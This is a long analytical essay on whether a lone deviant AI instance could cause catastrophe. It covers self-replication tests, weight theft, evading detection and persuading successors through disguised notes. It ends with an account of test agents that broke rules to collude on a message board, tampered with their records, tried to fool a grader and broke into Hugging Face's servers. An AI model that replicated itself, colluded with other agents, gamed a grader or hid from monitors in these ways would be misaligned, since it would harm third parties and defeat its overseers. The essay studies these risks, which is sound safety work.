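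That output is much harder to convert into human work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tries two conversions in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, one instance does 36 days of human work every day. The second uses software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour, so it would need between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day of human work. By that measure, the same instance does between one and 11 days of human work every day. Epoch AI calls its estimate speculative, and both conversions apply only to tasks that the model can do.

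Even on the generous estimate, one instance does far less work than a large organisation. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at roughly 10,000, who supply 2.3 million days of work a year at 230 working days each. One instance would need between 175 and 5,800 years to match one year of their work, assuming it could do every part of their jobs, which today's models cannot. The instance is smaller still compared with the rest of the AI industry. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and one instance would account for one part in 2.2 million of that.

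The optimists are right that one thread of work cannot carry out a project on that scale. Some catastrophes may need far less labour, and others may need a longer effort than an instance can sustain. But the labour limit matters only if the instance has to stay a single thread.

### Spending somebody else's budget

Between 175 and 5,800 instances could do in one year the work that would take one instance 175 to 5,800 years. At $20 per million tokens, their output would cost between $11 million and $368 million. An instance that can start others and get someone to pay for them is therefore limited mainly by money.

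Sub-agents are the easiest way for an instance to grow, because the user or employer pays for them. Tunguz reports that OpenAI researchers in the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 of computing a day. At $173 each, that would pay for the output of about 40 instances. A deviant instance that controlled such a budget could get about 44 to 1,460 days of human work done every day, roughly the output of a small company.

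If an instance ran many sub-agents, whoever pays the bill would see the expense. Matching the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would cost about $5 million a day at $20 per million tokens, which any finance department would notice. Operators can also cap spending or the number of sub-agents, and a cap works even if nobody has detected misconduct. However, an instance working inside an AI company may have the job of running experiments that take thousands of chips. It might then get a large allocation without breaking any rule, up to whatever limit its employer has chosen.

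An instance without a generous employer would need its own money. It could earn it, for example by doing freelance programming under a false name, or steal it. It would then have to either buy access to a commercial model, which the provider could withdraw, or rent chips and run copies itself.

### Who holds the weights

To run copies of itself without the company's servers, an instance needs the model's weights. An instance of a commercial model normally does not have them, because they stay on those servers. When an agent works on a customer's computer, a program there sends the instance's text to the data centre, receives the next few words or a command, and carries out any command. An instance that broke out of that computer and took every file on it would still be unable to run itself anywhere else, and if it lost access to the company's servers, it could leave behind only its notes.

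A deviant instance could try to steal its own weights, but it would have to break into one of the best-defended systems of a company that knows what they are worth. It could also open more accounts with the company and run new instances there, but the company could then shut them all down. Or it could use a different model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to copy the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, because neither could copy its own. A different model used this way would be a sub-agent rather than a copy. It would probably be weaker, and it would have whatever aims its own training gave it.

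Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, which anyone can download and nobody can take back, so an instance of such a model doesn't need to steal them. In some of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent worked out that its model was publicly available and, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine.

All the November releases that TecAdmin lists are closed, including the flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The weights barrier therefore applies to the strongest models but not to weaker, open ones. The gap between them is fairly short. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cites outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months.

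An instance that has the file still needs hardware that can hold it. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters and about 119 gigabytes of weights, on two H100s (data-centre chips made by Nvidia). A smaller model from the same family, Qwen3.6-27B, ran on a single A100, an older chip. Other open-weight models have around a trillion parameters. The last row of the table scales up from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to a model of that size, assuming the same number of bytes per parameter and the same rent per chip, with some room for working memory.

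| Size of model | Chips for one loaded copy | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 1 A100 | $24–48 |
| 122 billion parameters | 2 H100s | $120–192 |
| 1 trillion parameters (extrapolated) | about 16 H100s | about $960–1,540 |

A million dollars would rent enough A100s to run 57 to 114 copies of the smallest model for a year, but only two or three copies of the largest. The number of instances could be much higher, since several can share a loaded copy. But the small models that are cheap to spread are less capable, and each copy of a model capable enough to be dangerous needs a rack of expensive hardware.

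### Tests of self-copying

Researchers have studied the full sequence, from getting resources to running copies that evade shutdown, for several years. In 2024 METR described it as a distinct threat called "rogue replication". Developers have since given it less weight in their policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities that can hold up a release to a list of research topics.

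Meanwhile, models' measured ability to get resources and copy themselves has grown. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, whose 86 tasks in 20 families cover getting resources, taking weights, setting up copies on new machines and keeping them running. They judged that none of the five models they tested was a credible threat, though all were improving quickly. Models did well on many components but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of passing at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. This is a low threshold, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries has about an even chance of passing at least once in ten.

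On 11 of those evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, which involve getting money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. The institute thinks they are unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

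The UK AI Security Institute says a model that can't do RepliBench's component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all may still fail to. *SOCK* (2025), a rival benchmark, says earlier experiments under-represented the limits on computing power, the money to pay for it, and how much text a model can keep in view.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, then tested the whole sequence at once. They gave an agent one prompt telling it to break into a server they had deliberately made vulnerable and install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. Success rates rose much more steeply between generations of the closed models. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of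 its runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%.

The new copies could also repeat the attack. In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a single prompt across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, and the researchers then stopped it. In a more controlled series with the larger model, the success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third.

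These percentages leave out refusals, which were common. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of its first-stage runs, and GPT-5.4 refused 56%. Refusals protect less with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. They would also protect little against an instance that is already deviant.

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. That takes just over three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33%, and 17 at a rate of 6%. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make in the experiment, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intrusion, so a copy would have time for 17 attempts. Finding 17 suitable machines would be harder. The researchers supplied the address of each target, and each target had a single easy flaw, no further defences,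 and chips large enough to run the model. They expect finding such machines on the internet to be the main bottleneck, but they did not test this. Few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips.

The UK AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts by AI instances to copy themselves in its tests, but experimenters can elicit such attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Results like this fit the worry about unusual situations.

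*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an independent variation on a well-known AI forecast, imagined self-copying AIs spreading beyond human oversight from the middle of 2026. In May of that year, Air and colleagues could cite only experimental cases of self-copying. This counts against the scenario's timing but is weaker evidence against the risk itself, because the experiments show that the ability went from nearly absent to common in the strongest models in less than a year.

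### What falling prices change

Commercial prices for AI models fell repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. Franzen reports that in September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the price of their predecessors or less, and that both scored higher on benchmarks. OpenAI's price list from before the November releases shows Sol's output price falling from $20 to $10 per million tokens and lists GPT-6 Astra, then the flagship, at $50. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports that the flagship's successor in November cost 20% less. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6 Astra on one coding test at about a fifth of the cost.

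Claims like this from makers should be read with care. According to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*, Google says Gemini 4 Neon performs at least as well as Gemini 4 Carbon and is 60% cheaper. Neon's list price is only 25% below Carbon's December price, so most of the claimed saving must come from something else, such as using fewer tokens for the same task.

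If OpenAI's claim holds beyond that one test, the cost of a day's output at the level of September's flagship fell from $432 to $86 in under three months. A further fivefold fall from the $20 rate would cut the cost of the year of work by 10,000 people to between $2 million and $74 million. Companies will also run more instances as they get cheaper, which raises the number of runs in which something could go wrong.

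Falling prices matter less to an instance that copies itself, because it has to find hardware that can hold the whole model. For that instance, the important trend is that models of a given size are becoming more capable. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never completed the copying task, but its successor, with the same number of parameters and on the same single chip, succeeded in 13% of runs.

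Pessimists can reply that a clever enough AI would need very little hardware to begin with. Most players of the war game in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* thought that the hidden AI, left with only a few computers, would probably find a way to expand its power by hacking, manipulating people or some method nobody had considered. But they were judging an imaginary superintelligence, and they had also switched off the AIs that could have opposed it. An AI the size of today's largest open-weight models might also be hard to hide, because each of those computers would need about 16 data-centre chips, which draw a lot of power and are much easier to find than a laptop.

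Cheaper computing helps a deviant instance cause only some kinds of catastrophe. If the harm takes a fixed amount of work, such as causing $1 billion of damage to companies whose defences stay the same, each fall in price lets an instance do it on a smaller budget. Taking permanent control over humanity, however, means competing with everyone else who has computers, and they can also buy more when prices fall. An instance with one two-millionth of a large company's computing power would still have the same fraction after prices fell to a tenth, unless it had found a way to grow faster than its opponents.

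## Does a catastrophe need sustained effort, and can one instance sustain it?

Cheap computing helps an instance only while it keeps working towards the same goal. Optimists argue that large harms take many steps over weeks or months, and that a lone instance is unlikely to last that long. They expect it to make a mistake it can't undo, drift from its plan, reach the end of its run, or do something that a person or monitoring system notices.

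Carlsmith includes two related requirements among the conditions an AI must meet before it seeks power in the way he worries about. The first, "adequate execution coherence", means that the AI behaves consistently enough to carry out the plan it chose. He notes that people often fail at this, as when somebody resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. The second, an "adequate time horizon", means that the AI cares about consequences far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An agent that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Researchers more often use "time horizon" for a measure of ability, so *patience* is a less confusing name for this condition.

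Carlsmith thinks today's agents already have execution coherence, at least in a weak form. He finds patience harder to assess, because many of the tasks people want AIs to do are short. But some jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years, require patience, and a model could also acquire it by accident, for example by taking "harmlessness" to include minimising harm in the distant future. An agent could destroy a hospital's records by mistake without having either execution coherence or patience.

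### The odds of finishing a long plan

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability r, and any failure ends the plan. The whole plan then succeeds with probability r^n.

| Chance that each step succeeds | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 98% | 67% | 36% | 1.8% |
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 0.004% |

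The chance of avoiding discovery follows the same formula. If somebody has a 5% chance each day of noticing the instance and shutting it down, it lasts 20 days on average, and its chance of lasting 60 days is about 5%. A plan that needs 50 steps at 98% each and takes 60 days would then succeed 1.7% of the time. Any one instance would very likely fail, but at the earlier example's rate of 3.65 attempts a year, one would succeed about every 16 years on average.

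The 5% is a guess, but a reasonable one. Air and colleagues report that companies take a median of ten days to notice an intrusion. If the daily risk of detection were constant, that median would imply a risk of 6.7% per day, and only 1.6% of intrusions would go unnoticed for 60 days.

### Where these odds mislead

Most mistakes don't end a plan. When a program crashes, for example, the agent can read the error message, fix the bug and try again. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 95% chance of succeeding, a 4% chance of failing harmlessly, and a 1% chance of failing in a way that exposes the instance. An instance that retries after every harmless failure completes a step with probability 0.95 / 0.96, or about 99%. Retrying raises its chance of completing 50 steps from 8% to 59%. Its chance of success therefore depends mainly on the rate of errors it can't recover from, which may be much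 lower than its ordinary error rate.

Retrying helps less when an agent fails for lack of ability rather than bad luck. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each try had even odds on every task, the chance of at least one success in three independent tries would be 87.5%. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, that chance would be 62.5%. A plan with a step beyond the model's ability fails however often the instance tries, unless the instance finds a way around that step.

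However, an instance is more likely to go undiscovered for a long time if the risk of discovery varies between places than if the same average risk applies everywhere. Suppose half of all attempts happen in well-watched places, where the daily risk is 10%, and half in neglected ones, where it is 1%. About 27% of attempts would last 60 days, nearly all of them in the neglected places. If every attempt instead faced the average first-day risk of 5.5% each day, about 3% would last that long.

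Sixty days of work for a person may also take an AI much less time. Epoch AI's rough conversions put one instance's output at between one and 11 days of human work per day. At the top of that range, the instance would finish in five and a half days and, at the same daily risk of detection, have a 75% chance of escaping notice. Some steps don't get faster, such as waiting for a delivery or for an employee to answer an email.

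Sub-agents could also shorten the project if the work divides neatly among them. Twenty could do 60 days of work in three. If the project runs a 5% risk of discovery each day, however many sub-agents are working, its chance of escaping notice rises from 5% to 86%. If each sub-agent runs its own 5% daily risk, the chance stays at 5%, because 20 sub-agents working for three days is still 60 agent-days.

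Some harms don't need a long plan. An agent that already has administrator rights could delete a company's data and backups within minutes. A 5% daily risk of discovery is only about 0.2% per hour, so the agent would probably finish before anyone noticed. Only controls that work before a command runs can stop it, such as a filter that screens each action or a rule that no single account may delete backups.

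### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its basic form the curve is

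P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^k)

where T is the task's length in human time, P(T) is the agent's chance of success, k sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50% time horizon. METR reads off the 80% horizon where the same curve crosses 80%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can keep working. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build a whole workplace chat app. That shows a run can stay on track for more than a day, but an example chosen by the developer doesn't show how often this happens.

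In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success and about three hours at 80%. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its test suite has too few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026), gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

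These figures give a rough check on the step-by-step arithmetic. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting through three hours of work, and a 16-hour task were simply a chain of such stretches, it would finish the task about 30% of the time. METR's figure is at least 50%. Part of the difference is probably due to agents correcting mistakes along the way, and part to the pattern in GPT-5's results. If a model reliably succeeds on some long tasks and reliably fails on others, its success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would under the chain calculation.

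Extending the curve to a month of human work, about 160 hours, gives Mythos Preview a success rate of about 13%, and extending it to a year gives about 2%. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because METR's measurements stop far short of a month and the 16-hour figure is only a lower bound. The estimates do suggest that Mythos Preview could already complete month-long projects occasionally, though not reliably, if the projects resembled METR's tests.

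The measurements have other errors. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Mythos Preview's anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

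The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of an AI's time horizon represent equal progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he finds that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between tasks of two and 30 minutes and rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Early gains in time horizons may be a poor guide to how soon agents will manage tasks of several weeks.

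METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

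### Long tasks in real workplaces

A harmful project would be messier than a benchmark, and AI companies' own records are a better guide to messy work. OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Their completion rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

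In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam uses such records to argue that the METR chart greatly overstates what agents can do at work.

| Where the tasks come from | Success rate | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 50% | At least 16 hours |
| METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | About 3 hours (4 in Naam's account) |
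| OpenAI's research work | 46% | 2–4 hours |
| OpenAI's research work | 35% | 4–8 hours |
| OpenAI's research work, adjusted by Naam | 80% | About 16 minutes |
| Google's internal work | 80% | About 9 minutes |

Naam's adjustment raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the remaining gap arises because the two kinds of record measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task. An expert who knows the system can be up to ten times as fast, so the same job counts as longer on METR's scale. An instance that breaks into an unfamiliar network resembles METR's newcomers, while one that sabotages the system it works on every day resembles OpenAI's staff.

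The bigger difficulty for a harmful project is that agents are good at some kinds of work and bad at others. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run models and 29% at building environments to train and test them. A project that needed one task of each kind, with no retries and no human help, would succeed about 4% of the time. The odds depend largely on the weakest skill, and an instance acting in secret can't ask a colleague to do the tasks it is bad at.

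A covert project also requires judgement that neither set of records covers. The agent must decide whether a supervisor is becoming suspicious, or whether an unusual login will trigger an alarm, and it gets no test result showing that it was wrong before somebody shuts it down. Nobody is trying to catch the agents in METR's tests, and people are available to help those at OpenAI. Even at Anthropic, where METR found that AI had sharply accelerated research, most of the gain came from people using it as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

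### Do long runs stay coherent?

An agent may have the ability for every step and still lose the thread. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI failures look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a muddle. They ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes follow no pattern.

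They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about behaviour linked to AI risk. Failures grew more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this trend on its own, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

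Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Incoherence rose with each step, and larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

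Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This supports the optimists less than it seems to, because the measure compares separate runs rather than the beginning and end of one run. If a model passes a software test in nine runs out of ten, the error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of 0.9. By the same calculation, a harmful act that occurs in one run in a million would have an error-incoherence of 0.999999, even if the AI pursued its goal methodically throughout that run.

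The finding is therefore good evidence that failures on hard tasks will differ between copies, as we would expect if a single instance deviated alone. It is much weaker evidence that such an instance would fail to pursue its goal consistently. The experiment with the step-by-step algorithm comes closer to testing this because it tracks the error during a run, but those models were imitating a simple calculation. The commercial models date from 2025, and none of the tests came close to the length of a project lasting several weeks.

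Checking can also reduce incoherence. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 answers left about 1/32 of it. They note that an agent often can't do the same with actions in the world, because it can't undo them. It can still draft an email ten times before sending one, or ask ten sub-agents to check a plan. An instance with a large budget can therefore make itself somewhat more consistent, except in the steps where it has to act.

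### Efforts that outlast a run

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history outgrows that limit, the program running it can replace the older part with a summary and let the agent continue. This is still one instance because the run hasn't ended, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, including any part of its plan.

A project can continue after an instance's run ends only if another instance takes it over, so more than one instance does the work. The first instance could start its successor itself, for example by scheduling a program that launches a new run every morning with instructions from a saved file. That counts as self-copying. It could instead leave the plan in notes for a run that a user or the company's own software starts, which counts as recruitment.

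Carlsmith's older definition, which groups copies by shared goals and descent, would call such a chain a single AI. This fits the danger better in one respect, since a plan does the same harm whoever finishes it. But it obscures the fact that any successor may reject the plan. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that a plan lasts through 30 daily handovers is only 4%. Successors with the same weights reading the same notes are not independent, however. If the first accepts the plan, the next probably will too, so the chance could be anywhere up to about 90%.

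The first instance also has to care about what happens after its own run, which requires more than the patience Carlsmith's ten-minute coder lacks. A copy that wants power only for itself would have no reason to leave a plan behind.

Leaving notes also puts the instance at risk of detection. A saved plan stays on disk after the run ends, so an operator who searches agents' files can find it without catching any instance in the act. The instance could disguise the plan, but the notes would have to look innocent to the operator and still be clear to a successor that remembers nothing.

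## Would other instances join a deviant one, refuse it or report it?

A successor that finds a harmful plan in its notes can carry it out, ignore it or tell somebody, and so can any other instance that a deviant one asks for help. Optimists expect nearly all of them to refuse, arguing that a rare accident made one instance go wrong and that the others had the same good training as the millions that behave well. Some instances might also alert their users, which could end the plan.

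Pessimists reply that if a flaw in the weights helped make the first instance deviate, every copy it contacts has the same flaw.

Whether other instances would join a deviant one depends on why it deviated. If the cause was an unlikely random sample of words, other instances would almost always have behaved well in its place, and most would probably refuse. If the model is scheming, the other instances are already allies. If an unusual situation caused the deviation, their response is harder to predict, because a message can recreate that situation for every instance that reads it.

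### What cooperation would require

Carlsmith thinks that anyone who predicts coordinated power-seeking must explain three things besides why the AIs are misaligned: why they would be able to coordinate, why coordinating would be in their interest, and why they would prefer it to the alternatives, including a deal with humans that leaves the humans a real share of power. The second is not obvious, because AIs with different values would have to divide whatever they won, and each would get less.

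Copies of the same model that want the same outcome don't need to agree on how to split the gains, so they meet the requirement about interests more easily than unrelated agents would. Carlsmith also expects some correlation in alignment between different fine-tuned versions of a model, between successive generations, and even between AIs that different companies trained with similar techniques. Using a different model as a guard may therefore help less than it seems to.

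A potential recruit faces much the same choice as any AI that is considering going rogue, and Carlsmith lists what such an AI would weigh. His list can be simplified into an inequality. The recruit joins if

q × G − (1 − q) × L − I > H

where q is the chance that the plan works, G is what success is worth to the recruit, L is what failure costs it, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and H is the value of its best honest option.

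Suppose that passing a test is worth 1, getting caught is worth −0.5, and scruples about cheating subtract 0.1 whether or not the plan works. An instance with an 80% chance of passing honestly would join a plan to cheat only if the plan had more than a 93% chance of working. An instance whose task is impossible would join at any chance above 10%, because it was going to fail anyway and so loses nothing by getting caught. In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally put a large number of agents in that second position.

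### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a target program and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each was supposed to work in isolation and to use one specified flaw in its target. It isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw is exploitable, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. The agents weren't told which targets these were.

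The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but did not pay them, and it could remove confidential details from their report.

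They found that the agents communicated with one another against the rules and altered some records of their own work, although the alterations they saw were all small tests.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible started what became the main message board by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

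Within an hour of the first post, one agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. That would have been enough for a perfect score, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that another AI would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag by unintended means, so they spent most of the next four days trying to fool that grader.

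On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget found the board. The founder, which was running out of budget, sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer enthusiastically took over the work and became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

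The agents hoped that private data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, would show how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that let it read files on the company's servers. After another agent reproduced this and posted the method, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon a third agent got its own code running on the servers and began assigning others to specialised "lanes". By early on 12 July the agents had spread much further through the company's systems and reached private databases and code.

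At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's leading coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack, and none had found a reliable way to fool the imaginary grader.

### Why so many joined

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. This seems to be strong evidence against the optimists' prediction that instances would refuse.

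But the 533 were not a random sample of well-behaved instances, because agents usually found the board while already searching for a way to cheat on an impossible task. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then no more than 6% of the agents launched reached the board. If targets were spread evenly among all the agents, at least 6,000 had impossible tasks, and four out of five of those never appeared there. They may have given up honestly, cheated alone or never come across the board.

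The agents' reasoning also suggests that they joined more because of a shared motive than because of persuasion. Wijk and colleagues had AI classifiers tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
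| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the test target | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these tags closely, but only a quarter of the agents had an assignment from another agent, and nearly all wanted something for their own test. A general method of fooling the grader would also have helped every agent without hurting the others, so they had nothing to divide. The agents therefore easily met Carlsmith's requirement about interests, which is a serious obstacle for AIs that want power for different ends.

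The attack also did not depend on one ringleader. Agents had used a similar board in June. When the July runs began, a group of agents started another one about five hours before the founder, who didn't know about it, opened the main board. If the founder had solved its task and stopped, agents would probably have gathered on another board. The incident looks more like many instances meeting the same bad situation, each inclined to respond in the same way and able to share information, than like one deviant instance corrupting well-behaved ones.

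The two models in the test may have differed in how readily they joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and about 5% were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off Sol's usual filters against hacking for the test. The transcripts of agents that used the board include 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. That would mean that roughly 60% of the research model's instances on the board attacked Hugging Face, compared with about 30% of Sol's. The comparison is crude, since the 5% is rounded and Sol's runs may have ended sooner. But if the gap is real, the tendency to join depends on the model as well as the situation, and developers have some control over it.

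One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents' training had in some cases included collaborating with other agents. An agent trained this way might treat a stranger's request as a legitimate instruction, though the investigators didn't look into this. Companies want their agents to cooperate, but an agent that obeys any other agent that sounds organised would be easy for a deviant one to recruit.

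### Agents that gave up their own task

The clearest signs of persuasion come from a smaller group. Some projects needed experiments that would probably ruin the test for the agent that ran them, such as deliberately crashing a target to see whether an easier version would load in its place. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer.

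One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. It reluctantly went ahead after another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the information would "save hundreds". An agent with a very large budget left also hesitated to end its run early, until others persuaded it. In a separate experiment, a volunteer tried to force its own system to reset and never came back, and the board told everyone else not to try it.

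These agents thought they had little to lose. Most had already seen their flag and expected the grader to disqualify them for it, so H was close to zero again. The agent with the large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

Even so, pure self-interest doesn't explain what they did, because an agent whose run has ended gains nothing from what the others learn. One described leaving a monitoring program behind as altruistic, since it would never see the result. Selfish copies would make unreliable conspirators, but these instances cared at least a little about what happened to other agents after their own runs ended.

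### What the group gained from working together

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents using the board reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The best example is learning how answers were graded. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the grading, but it can arrange for information to reach other agents that are still running. Early attempts revealed only that something had read the flag. On 11 July, after other agents had contributed advice and code, one attempt recovered the beginning of the command that ran the grading. A lone instance couldn't have done this however long it ran, because no other agent would have been there to receive the information.

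The agents also built altered, hackable versions of many test targets and shared tools that gave others easier access to the internet. They divided the work and tracked who was responsible for what.

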